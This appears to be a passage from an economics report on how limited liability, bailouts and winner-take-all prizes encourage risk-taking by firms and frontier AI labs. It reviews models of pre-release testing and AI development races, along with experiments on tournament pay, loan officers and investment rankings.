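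Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. If its assets fall to 70, the deposit insurer pays the missing 30, as though the shareholders had sold the insurer the assets for 100 and repaid the depositors. The insurance is worth nothing to a bank whose assets are certain to be worth 100. If the assets are equally likely to end at 130 or 70, the insurance pays 15 on average. Unless the bank's premium rises to match, its shareholders gain an average of 15 by choosing the riskier assets, all at the insurer's expense.

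Guarantees also remove a check on risk-shifting. In the previous section, a lender who foresaw the hasty release would lend 60 only if promised 110 in return. If the government guaranteed the loan, the lender could safely accept a promise of 60, because the government would pay the missing 50 if the release went badly. The guarantee would cost the government 25 on average. The shareholders would expect 60 from haste and 40 from care, and nobody would charge them for the extra 20.

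A company that expects a bailout has the same option without paying a premium. In *Incentive effects of benevolent intervention*, Chaney and Thakor modeled companies that know the government may guarantee their loans. Such companies may choose riskier investments and take on more debt, so the government's commitments could turn out much larger than they look. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the effect of expected government help "charity hazard."

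A lab's incentive to avoid harming outsiders depends on whom the government would rescue. If the government compensates the victims but lets the lab go bankrupt, the owners still lose their 100. If the government pays the claims to keep the lab open, the owners lose nothing. Expecting a rescue can affect rich companies too. A lab with assets of 1,000 would normally take the precaution, because skipping it costs 20 on average. If the lab expects the government to pay 80% of the bill, that cost falls to 4 and the lab no longer takes the precaution.

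### Harm that nobody could collect

If the accident would destroy the courts or kill everyone who could bring a claim, the company's expected damages are zero, however rich it is. Private insurance doesn't help, because an insurer that never expects to face a claim would charge nothing for the risk, whether or not the company takes the precaution. Only something that takes effect before the disaster can deter the company, such as a fee based on expected harm, a safety rule or a criminal penalty for skipping the precaution.

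The company's owners do have a private reason to take care if a disaster would kill them along with everyone else. No corporate structure can limit that loss, but it is a tiny part of the total. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer who suffers as much as any other person counts only one of the N + 1 shares of harm that society counts, where N is the number of households.

Suppose that 1,000 people own a company, and that each would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for $10,000. A release that carried this risk would cost them $10 million in total. If it put all of the world's roughly eight billion people at the same risk, the total cost at the same rate would be $80 trillion, eight million times as much. Owners who considered only their own interests would approve the release if it earned them more than $10 million. Even if they valued their own lives a thousand times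 more highly, they would count only 1/8,000 of the harm to everyone. The $80 trillion also leaves out people not yet born.

Most owners care about their families, and many care about strangers, so they may be much more reluctant to take deadly risks than if they cared only about themselves. That reluctance also depends on their beliefs, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to fear dying from it.

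### Testing before release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether mandatory testing could make up for developers' limited ability to pay. In their model, a single developer chooses how novel an algorithm to build, and the more novel it is, the more uncertain its harm. In the first period, the developer can test the algorithm on a small group of users or release it to everyone. In the second, it has more information and either releases or withdraws the algorithm. The damages it owes in each period are capped at that period's revenue.

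Suppose releasing an algorithm would earn its developer 10 and has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 200. The expected harm is 20, so society would be better off if the algorithm were held back. But the developer can lose no more than its revenue of 10, so it expects to pay only 1 in damages and releases the algorithm.

A test that reveals the harm in advance changes the developer's decision. If the test shows that the harm will be 200, the developer withdraws the algorithm, because releasing it would mean handing over all its revenue and also suffering a little from the harm itself. If the test shows no harm, the developer releases it. In the 2023 version of the model, mandatory testing combined with capped liability therefore comes close to the social optimum. The main drawback is that testing delays algorithms that were safe enough to release at once. Developers release too quickly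 under capped liability alone, and they build algorithms that are too novel when there is testing with regulatory approval but no liability.

This result depends on the assumption that a test reveals the harm perfectly, even with a tiny group of users. The 2026 version drops that assumption, and capped liability then fails after the test as well as before it. Suppose that a worrying test result raises the chance of harm to one in two. The expected harm of a release is now 100, but the developer expects to pay only half of its revenue of 10 and still releases. With h for the harm and r for the revenue, the developer overvalues the release by

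E[max(h − r, 0)],

which is the average damage beyond what it can pay. Here that is 95. The expression has the shape of an option, so more uncertainty about the harm tends to widen the gap.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore now recommend mandatory testing followed by regulatory approval. The regulator would limit the size of the test and use the results to decide whether the developer may release. In their model, this reaches the social optimum even when developers have limited liability. It also addresses developers who are more optimistic than the regulator, for whom even unlimited liability can fail because a developer who expects no harm expects to pay nothing. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of using limited release to learn about risks. Anthropic chose that restriction itself, whereas the proposal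 would let a regulator impose one.

The case for approval depends on some strong assumptions. The 2026 model takes the algorithm as given, so it leaves out the choice of novelty that made approval insufficient in the 2023 model. It measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs about risk, which could be wrong. It also makes harm proportional to the number of users, so a small test can do only a little damage. This excludes AI systems that could cause a catastrophe with only a few users. The model also has a single developer, which can spend time on testing without losing its market to a rival.

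## How winner-take-all prizes reward high-variance strategies

Frontier labs have rivals, unlike the single developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, and much of the reward may go to whichever lab finishes first. Such a prize can make a lab gamble even if all its staff and investors hold plain shares.

Suppose a rival's next model will score 80 on the tests that customers care about, and the lab with the higher score wins a market worth 100. A lab whose model would score 70 for certain wins nothing. If it switches to a training method with equal odds of scoring 55 or 85, its average score is still 70, but its expected winnings rise from 0 to 50. A lab whose model would score 90 for certain has the opposite incentive, because switching to a method with equal odds of scoring 75 or 105 would cut its expected winnings from 100 to 50.

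The payoff is nonlinear because the company's value stays at zero up to a score of 80 and then jumps to 100. A lab below that threshold gains from taking risks, much as the holder of an option does, because it could win the prize and has no value to lose. A lab above the threshold is in the position of a lender and does better to avoid risk, since a higher score adds nothing and a lower one could lose it the prize.

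### A laggard two steps behind

Suppose a lab is two steps behind its rival with one round of the race left, and the rival will advance one more step. The lab can safely advance one step too, but it will then lose. It can instead try a shortcut that has a 0.3 probability of moving it four steps, which is enough to win. If the shortcut fails, the lab doesn't advance and its payoff falls by 10.

If the winner alone gets a prize of 100, the safe step is worth 0 and the shortcut is worth

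0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23.

If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, the safe step is worth 40 and the shortcut 39.

| Winner's prize / loser's prize | Safe step | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 23 |
| 80 / 20 | 20 | 31 |
| 60 / 40 | 40 | 39 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 43 |

The shortcut raises the laggard's chance of first place by 0.3 and costs 7 on average, so the laggard gains from it only if first place is worth at least 23 more than second. With a total prize of 100, the winner must get at least about 62%. If the total were 1,000 and the shortcut cost the same, the laggard would gamble whenever the winner got more than about 51%. The larger the market, the more equal the split has to be to prevent the gamble.

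When the winner takes everything, the laggard will accept very poor odds. A shortcut with a 10% chance of success moves it only 0.4 of a step on average but is still worth 1, while the safe step is worth nothing. The two labs together receive 100 whoever wins, so the shortcut mainly moves the prize from one to the other, at an average cost of 7, not counting any damage a failed shortcut does to outsiders.

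The leader might want to gamble too. If it could try the same shortcut, with independent odds, its chance of beating a gambling laggard would rise from 70% to 79%. That gain is worth slightly more than the 7 it would lose on average from failed attempts. Gambling is better partly because the shortcut moves a lab 1.2 steps on average, while the safe move covers one. If the shortcut's chance of success were 25%, both moves would cover one step on average, and the leader would do better to play safe, with an expected payoff of 75 instead of 73.75, though the laggard would still gamble.

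### Leaders, laggards and close races

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the same pattern appears in a race with no fixed end. Under those conditions, the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard chooses a risky one because it has nothing to lose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players of a simplified race game also took more risks when they were behind.

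Close races can be riskier still. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models two players who choose how much their relative position will fluctuate but cannot change its average path. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a simple further condition, both take risks when neither has a large lead, and one of them soon becomes dominant. If frontier labs resemble these players, a close race gives all of them a reason to gamble, including the one slightly ahead.

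A lab's appetite for risk depends on where it thinks it stands relative to its rivals. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) finds that overconfident contestants can take less risk than realistic ones, because each believes it is the favorite and wants to protect its lead. Executives who overrate their own lab might therefore be more careful than these models predict.

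A prize for coming first can also reduce effort. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) studied contests in which employees choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. They take too much risk and work too little, because effort matters less when luck decides more of the outcome. He found that an employer could prevent this by giving the top prize to the most moderate performance. A lab might be able to award staff bonuses this way, but nobody sets the rules for the market in which labs compete.

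### When the extra risk is wasteful

Some of this risk-taking is useful because society uses only the best result of parallel research, as in the earlier example of the ten ideas, and so gains from variety. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) asked whether competing firms still take more risk than is best for society. In their model, the winner collects the full social value of its result and the loser gets nothing.

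In one of their examples, firm 2 has a project whose value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Firm 1 can choose a similar project or one whose value falls between 3 and 6, with the same average. The expected payoffs, before costs, are as follows.

| | Firm 1 chooses 4 to 5 | Firm 1 chooses 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 2.33 | 2.61 |
| Firm 2 | 2.33 | 2.28 |
| Society, from the better result | 4.67 | 4.89 |

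The riskier project adds 0.22 to the value society receives, but firm 1 gains 0.28. The extra 0.06 comes from firm 2, which now loses some races in which it had a very good result. If the riskier project cost 0.25 more, firm 1 would still choose it, even though society would be worse off.

The excess is small here and does not always arise. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that firms take too much risk if very good results are not too rare, meaning that a result that is 1% better is less than 1% less likely. In *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1986), Bhattacharya and Mookherjee similarly found that the gap between private and social risk depends on how lopsided the distribution of discovery dates is and how risk-averse the firms are.

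Dasgupta and Maskin also conclude that rivals choose projects that are too similar. A firm that tries a different approach raises the chance that one firm succeeds when the other fails, but its rival gets part of that benefit. The worst outcome in these models is a disappointing discovery, while models of AI races add the possibility of a disaster.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is a success with probability s and a disaster otherwise. When μ is large, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

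Every team gets a payoff of 0 from a disaster. In a success, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. When e is 1, the prize is winner-take-all, and a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They begin with n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

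s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n),

with full safety if this comes to 1 or more. Adding teams lowers safety because each one is less likely to win, and so gives less weight to the danger of its own AI.

Information changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams cut the most corners. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes very few precautions. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

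| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more information usually increase the danger. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams gamble and the leading team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

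The model leaves out some dangers because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and that each team chooses its safety level once. The value of e is also open to question, since losing a market to a competitor costs a company money, whereas a disaster might kill its staff. If teams thought that losing was only a hundredth as bad as a disaster, so that e was 0.01, the risk with five teams and μ = 2 would be about 1% at most, whatever the teams knew.

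### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about fear of disaster. In this model, a larger catastrophe does nothing to slow the race. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. A safe AGI is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S, and an unsafe one costs each player D. The payoffs are

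leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. A player deciding whether to lead or follow subtracts one payoff from the other, and the catastrophe drops out:

leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

Suppose the winner takes the whole value of AGI, which is 30, and deploying it costs 10. AGI is safe with a probability of 0.8, and in a catastrophe each player loses 100. The leader then expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each player would rather lead. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the leader expects to lose 186 and the follower 200, so leading is still better by 14.

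When D = 100, players want to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader loses on average if it is worth less than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait unless AGI was worth more than 62.5. The region widens as the danger grows, and when D = 1,000 it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself, even if it convinced both players that the danger was greater than they had thought.

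Sharing the prize makes following more attractive. Players then wait for the value the planner would choose if the follower's share is at least

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 40% when D is 100 and about 49% when D is 1,000. With an equal split, neither player wants to lead at any value of AGI, because the leader alone pays the cost of deployment. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a commitment to share extraordinary profits, as a way to guarantee the follower's share. A penalty that only the deployer pays also changes the decision, since it doesn't appear in the follower's payoff.

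The risk of catastrophe can make players race harder if they think they differ in safety. Suppose one player believes its own AGI has a 0.8 probability of being safe and its rival's only 0.7. Its advantage from leading is then 14 + 0.1D, where D is the loss from a catastrophe. This is 24 when D is 100 and 114 when D is 1,000. Tan calls the 0.1D term the saviour premium, and argues that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all justified moving fast by claiming to be safer than their rivals. By the same formula, a player who thought its rival was safer would be more willing to follow.

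### Whether holding back reduces the danger

The catastrophe cancels out of the player's decision only if the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment even if the player holds back. If neither player deploys, both get 0, which is better than the leader's expected loss of 6, so a player who trusted its rival to wait would wait too. Tan acknowledges a 2025 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the shared danger is large enough, but replies that it describes players who have not started racing. Tan's result covers a race against an opponent who will deploy regardless.

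Even then, holding back may delay deployment. In Tan's model, AGI becomes safer the longer players wait, but players choose between leading and following at the same date. Suppose a less hurried rival would deploy later, raising the probability of safety from 0.8 to 0.85. The follower's expected loss would fall to 0.15D, while the leader's payoff would stay at 14 − 0.2D. The advantage of leading would then be 14 − 0.05D, which is negative whenever D exceeds 280, so even a small effect on safety is enough to make a large catastrophe a deterrent again.

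In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built this effect into a model of two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. A leading firm that pauses therefore reduces the danger to both firms, at least until its rival catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and the firms ignore any other harm.

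Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). The part that comes from a firm's own racing is (1 − g)α. In one of the paper's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so these amounts are 0.5 and 1. The outcome depends on how they compare with the rate at which disasters would strike in a race:

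- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that start level with safety research cannot sustain restraint.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other.
- Above 1, restraint is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike in Tan's, greater danger favors restraint. Information also has a different effect than in *Racing to the Precipice*. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. Their firms use information to detect and respond to a rival's acceleration, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can use it only to decide how many corners to cut.

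*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) emphasizes that a racing lab still bears only part of the danger it creates. In the paper's model, a catastrophe destroys the future profits of all N labs, but each lab counts only one Nth of the hazard its own speed adds. With three labs under a common rule, another month of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would need a reduction of 8.3 points. Of that, impatience accounts for 0.25, the danger to the other labs' profits for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5.

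Gan applies the model to a period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Three labs | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Race with speed half as decisive | 29 months | 49% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

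These figures illustrate a scenario and don't estimate the actual risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The contest accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if Gan removes it after making each lab count all the hazard it creates.

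### How much of the prize the winner gets

AI is not a winner-take-all market today. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models close to the frontier, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. Coming second has also paid well. Anthropic released Claude after OpenAI released ChatGPT, yet Gerut put the combined stakes of Anthropic's seven cofounders at about $200 billion.

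Dasgupta and Maskin call winner-take-all an idealization of markets in which inferior inventions earn disproportionately little. A milder advantage is enough to cause a race. In Gan's main scenario, a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. A losing lab also keeps the value of the rest of its business. The labs still race at full speed because each month gained slightly improves their odds of winning a very valuable prize.

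Open-weight models do not necessarily end the contest. Gan shows that if every lab published its research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But a lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and any research it keeps private gives it another reason to hurry.

A lead of a few months could also become more valuable. In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up AI research, so the labs need about 15 months to make the first half of the progress and only three more to make the rest. A rival three months behind would be at the halfway point when the leader finished. It would catch up three months later, unless the leader had used that time to gain an advantage that no rival could undo. Tan assumes that the leader would succeed, leaving the follower with almost nothing. The present market provides little evidence either way. *Are we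 Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the size of the winner's advantage as adjustable and argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium.

Much of the evidence about what companies believe comes from executives' public statements, which may also be meant to persuade investors and governments. Gan cites an industry objection that a lab may lose its commercial lead if it slows down. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing frontier development, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Their support doesn't show whether they think the prize is winner-take-all, because someone who thinks second place is worthless has good reason to refuse to slow down alone but may welcome a rule that slows everyone.

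Labs act on the prize they expect, which may differ from the actual prize. The laggard in the earlier example would choose the shortcut if it believed the winner would take everything, even if the true split were 60/40 and the safe step were slightly better.

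## Laboratory and field experiments on bonuses, contests and AI races

The contest models assume that people respond to how prizes are structured. Experiments can test this by assigning people to different payoffs. In one recent experiment, players race to develop a risky technology. Others vary bonuses and prizes in more ordinary settings, such as lending and investment.

### A race between Safe and Unsafe

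*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is the source of the earlier finding that players took more risks when they were behind. That finding is weaker than it sounds, partly because of the rules of the game.

Players met online in pairs, each playing a company racing for "technological supremacy." In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points that round than Safe, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

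Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of their moves that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The table shows the average earnings, in points, of players who make the same move in every round.

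| Player's move | Rival's move | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |

Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, always choosing Unsafe earns more than always choosing Safe, even when the maximum risk is 90%, because the Safe player is certain to lose. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, always choosing Safe earns more than always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%. Mixing the two moves can earn even more. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, choosing Unsafe once against a Safe rival wins by half a step with only a 10% risk of a setback, and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

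### What the players did

The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected a player's taste for risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels. The researchers measured taste for risk by asking each player to pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an equal chance of 2 or 70, and this choice did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

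The researchers added the 10% level later, and players there chose Unsafe 64% of the time. People may therefore respond to a large enough cut in the danger, but the comparison is weak because the sessions took place at different times and 69% of players at the 10% level came from South Africa, compared with 23% at the 60% level. The difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant in the main regressions, which cover 338 players and control for nationality, age and sex.

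A rival's last move was a better predictor. Players who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This result is exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for it after seeing the data. In their preregistered statistical model, the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). They also warn that each move depends on the whole history of the race, so the figures don't show that one player's Unsafe move caused the other's.

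The evidence about falling behind is also exploratory, and it is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048) if the analysis includes the player's opening move and not significant (p = 0.113) if it doesn't. But after choosing Unsafe themselves, players were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

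A laggard might choose Unsafe because it fears losing and is gambling on catching up, or because it has given up on the prize and is collecting points. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player who is bound to lose can take the extra 1.4 points each round at no risk. At the 90% level, losing on purpose can even earn more points on average. If the rival always chooses Unsafe and the race lasts nine rounds, a player who opens with Safe and then chooses Unsafe finishes half a step behind with a certain 16.6 points, while matching the rival from the start yields an average of 6.8.

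The winner got 100 points and the loser none at every level of risk, so the experiment does not test whether convexity causes risk-taking. To test whether a more even split makes laggards play safe, as in the earlier example, an experiment would have to vary the prizes between races.

### Contests with different prizes

In *Risk-taking in tournaments*, Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016) used a simpler contest and varied the proportion of contestants who could win. People took more risk when there were fewer winners, as the theory predicts when prizes become more concentrated at the top.

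Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, compared a linear payoff with a contest. They gave 204 finance professionals €90 each to invest over eight periods. A safe asset returned 1.5% per period and a risky one returned 3.6% on average. Participants could borrow to invest up to twice their wealth in the risky asset, and each had a one-in-five chance of actually receiving the money.

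One group of players kept what their investments were worth. A second group was paid the same way but saw after each period how they ranked among six anonymous players. A third group played in tournaments of six, in which the top three shared all six players' wealth, with half going to the winner, and the bottom three got nothing.

Players with linear pay and no ranking put 88% of their wealth into the risky asset on average, and players in the tournament put in 111%. Players who only saw a ranking put in 104%, which is not significantly different from the tournament figure. On these averages, the ranking alone accounts for 16 of the 23 percentage points between the first two groups. Players in the ranking group invested about 6 points more in the risky asset for each place they fell, and those in the tournament about 8 points more. A player's place made no significant difference without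 a ranking or a tournament.

In the published version of their study, which covers 657 professionals and 432 students, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) report that both rankings and tournaments made underperforming professionals take more risk, while students responded only to tournaments. Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2019), in *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, found that public announcements of winners or losers had only a minor effect on professionals, because those who were behind already took more risk without them.

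This suggests that splitting the prize more evenly among AI companies might not be enough to reduce risk-taking in a race. Researchers who want their model to rank first on public leaderboards may take risks to get there even when second place pays almost as well.

The risky asset in Kirchler and colleagues' experiment had the higher average return, so rankings did not necessarily lead the professionals into bad investments. In *No Guts, No Glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2017) designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of people played that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when there were fewer contestants and when the researchers stopped telling them what the last winner had done. An earlier version of the paper, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015),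 reports that the winner's choice in one round strongly influenced competitors' risk-taking in the next. Contestants may copy a gamble because it happened to win, and AI labs could make the same mistake with a rival's successful shortcut.

People usually invest more cautiously when they check their results often, because they see more of the small losses along the way. In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2014), that caution disappeared under tournament pay, and people tended to take more risk the more often they evaluated their investments. The working paper (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2012) gives firmer evidence about laggards than the AI race game does. Trailing players took significantly more risk than those in front, and the further behind they were, the more risk they took.

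Whether a gamble helps a laggard depends partly on how the leader fares. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied two contestants who each choose a safe or a risky strategy. In their model, the choice depends on the size of the lead and on how closely the two risky outcomes are correlated, and participants in their laboratory experiment mostly behaved as the model predicts. Correlation would matter in the same way if two AI labs could both bet on a new training method that will either work for both or fail for both. The leader could then protect its lead by making the same bet as the laggard, which it could not do if the labs' bets succeeded or failed independently.

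### Loan officers on three bonus schemes

A bonus scheme can change how much of the loss from a bad decision falls on the person who made it. Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested this with 206 loan officers from Indian banks, who made 14,369 decisions on real loan applications. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers could pay the officers according to each loan's actual outcome.

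The payments below are in rupees per decision. An officer who cares only about average pay should approve a loan if its chance of repayment is above the figure in the last column.

| Scheme | Approve, loan repaid | Approve, loan defaults | Decline | Approve if chance of repayment exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest bonus | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Bonus with penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | 67% |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

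Loan officers approved about 71% of loans under the modest bonus and 8 percentage points more under the volume bonus. The penalty scheme reduced approvals only slightly, but officers read more of each file and became 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that later went bad. The lender's profit rose by $149 to $176 per approved loan, or about 3% of the median loan.

Like a stock option, the volume bonus protects the loan officer from the downside, but unlike an option, it pays no more for an excellent loan than for an adequate one. The penalty scheme changes both the size and the shape of the payments, so some of the officers' extra care may reflect the larger sums.

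Officers on the volume bonus still turned down about one in five files, although approving every file would have earned them the most. Cole and colleagues suggest that they did so out of concern for their careers and reputations. Officers also differed greatly in diligence, whatever their pay scheme. An officer at the 75th percentile looked at about 45% more of each file than one at the 25th, while moving from the modest bonus to the penalty scheme increased the amount officers looked at by about 23%. Selecting careful officers may therefore matter as much as the choice of pay scheme. Risk-averse officers did not respond to the schemes in a consistently different way from others.

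The experiment also tested limited liability directly. Cole and colleagues gave some officers on the penalty scheme 200 rupees, about $4.50, that they could lose through bad decisions. These officers read a little more and approved slightly fewer loans than others on the same scheme, but the differences were not significant. The test was mild, because an officer who approved all six files in a session would have broken even. Officers could lose money only by both approving bad loans and turning down good ones.

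Delaying payment had a larger effect. In some sessions, officers had to pay to see extra sections of a file. Compared with officers on the modest bonus, those on the penalty scheme bought 1.2 more sections when the researchers paid them immediately, but about 0.5 fewer when they paid three months later. Delay also seemed to make the volume bonus less harmful, since the loans officers approved under it became more profitable. If AI company staff discount distant money in the same way, shares they can't sell for years would weaken their incentives both to hurry and to take care.

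### Gambling with a client's money

The loan officers were judging past loans, so their mistakes cost nobody any money. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020), in *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, ran an experiment with 805 American finance professionals in which some of the losses fell on other people. Each professional chose between a guaranteed $2.25 and a gamble with a 75% chance of gaining $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. The gamble also averages $2.25, so it is a mean-preserving spread of the safe choice.

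The computer randomly assigned each professional a starting place in a ranking of six, and the ranking had no effect on pay. Some professionals played for themselves, while others played for real clients who had put in their own money and agreed in writing to cover any losses. Professionals who were behind in the ranking took more risk, about as readily for clients as for themselves. Making the client more visible did not change this. Tentative evidence suggests that the effect was weaker when professionals received a flat fee, which lends some support to paying safety evaluators in cash.

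Of these experiments, this one comes closest to studying harm to outsiders, but the clients shared in the gains and had agreed to the gamble. The victims of a hasty AI release might get no benefit from it and have no say in it. Professionals might be more reluctant to harm such people than to harm a client, or they might think about them less.

### From small games to AI companies

The prize in the AI race game was £2. With so little at stake, a player has little reason to avoid a gamble, like the employee with large outside wealth in the earlier example. An early employee of an AI lab whose fortune is tied up in the company has more reason to be cautious, so these experiments probably overstate how much risk such an employee would take. They may be a better guide to the behavior of wealthy investors who hold shares in many companies.

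Larger prizes could also make people compete harder. In the 2016 experiment, Kirchler and colleagues paid the professionals an average of nearly three times their usual hourly wage, but they acknowledge that monetary prizes might matter more at higher stakes.

Most of these games ended within an hour, and players had little reason to think about meeting their rivals again. AI labs compete for years and watch each other's releases. A lab that cuts corners may provoke its rivals into doing the same, and if players do copy each other's Unsafe moves, a long race could become steadily more dangerous. But a long race also gives labs time to build trust, and gives customers time to leave a lab that has an accident.

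Everyone in these experiments decided alone, whereas a major release at an AI company may need approval from several teams and perhaps the board. Such checks can stop a reckless employee, as long as the reviewers get honest information. The loan officers also rated the risk of each application, and these ratings did not affect their pay. Even so, officers on the volume bonus rated applications as safer than officers on the modest bonus did, so a bank relying on the ratings could have believed its loans were getting safer while they were getting worse.

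## Natural experiments on stock options and corporate risk

The players and loan officers in the experiments had little money at stake. A chief executive may hold tens of millions of dollars in the company's shares and options, but researchers can't assign that pay at random. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which something outside the company's control changes either what executives are paid or the risks they face.

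### Risky companies choose option pay

Companies whose chief executives hold more options tend to have more volatile share prices. *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) traces this finding to at least 1987 and lists more than a dozen later studies that agree with it. But the correlation would exist even if options had no effect on behavior. A board that wants a cautious executive to pursue risky projects has a reason to offer options, so the companies with the riskiest projects would grant the most.

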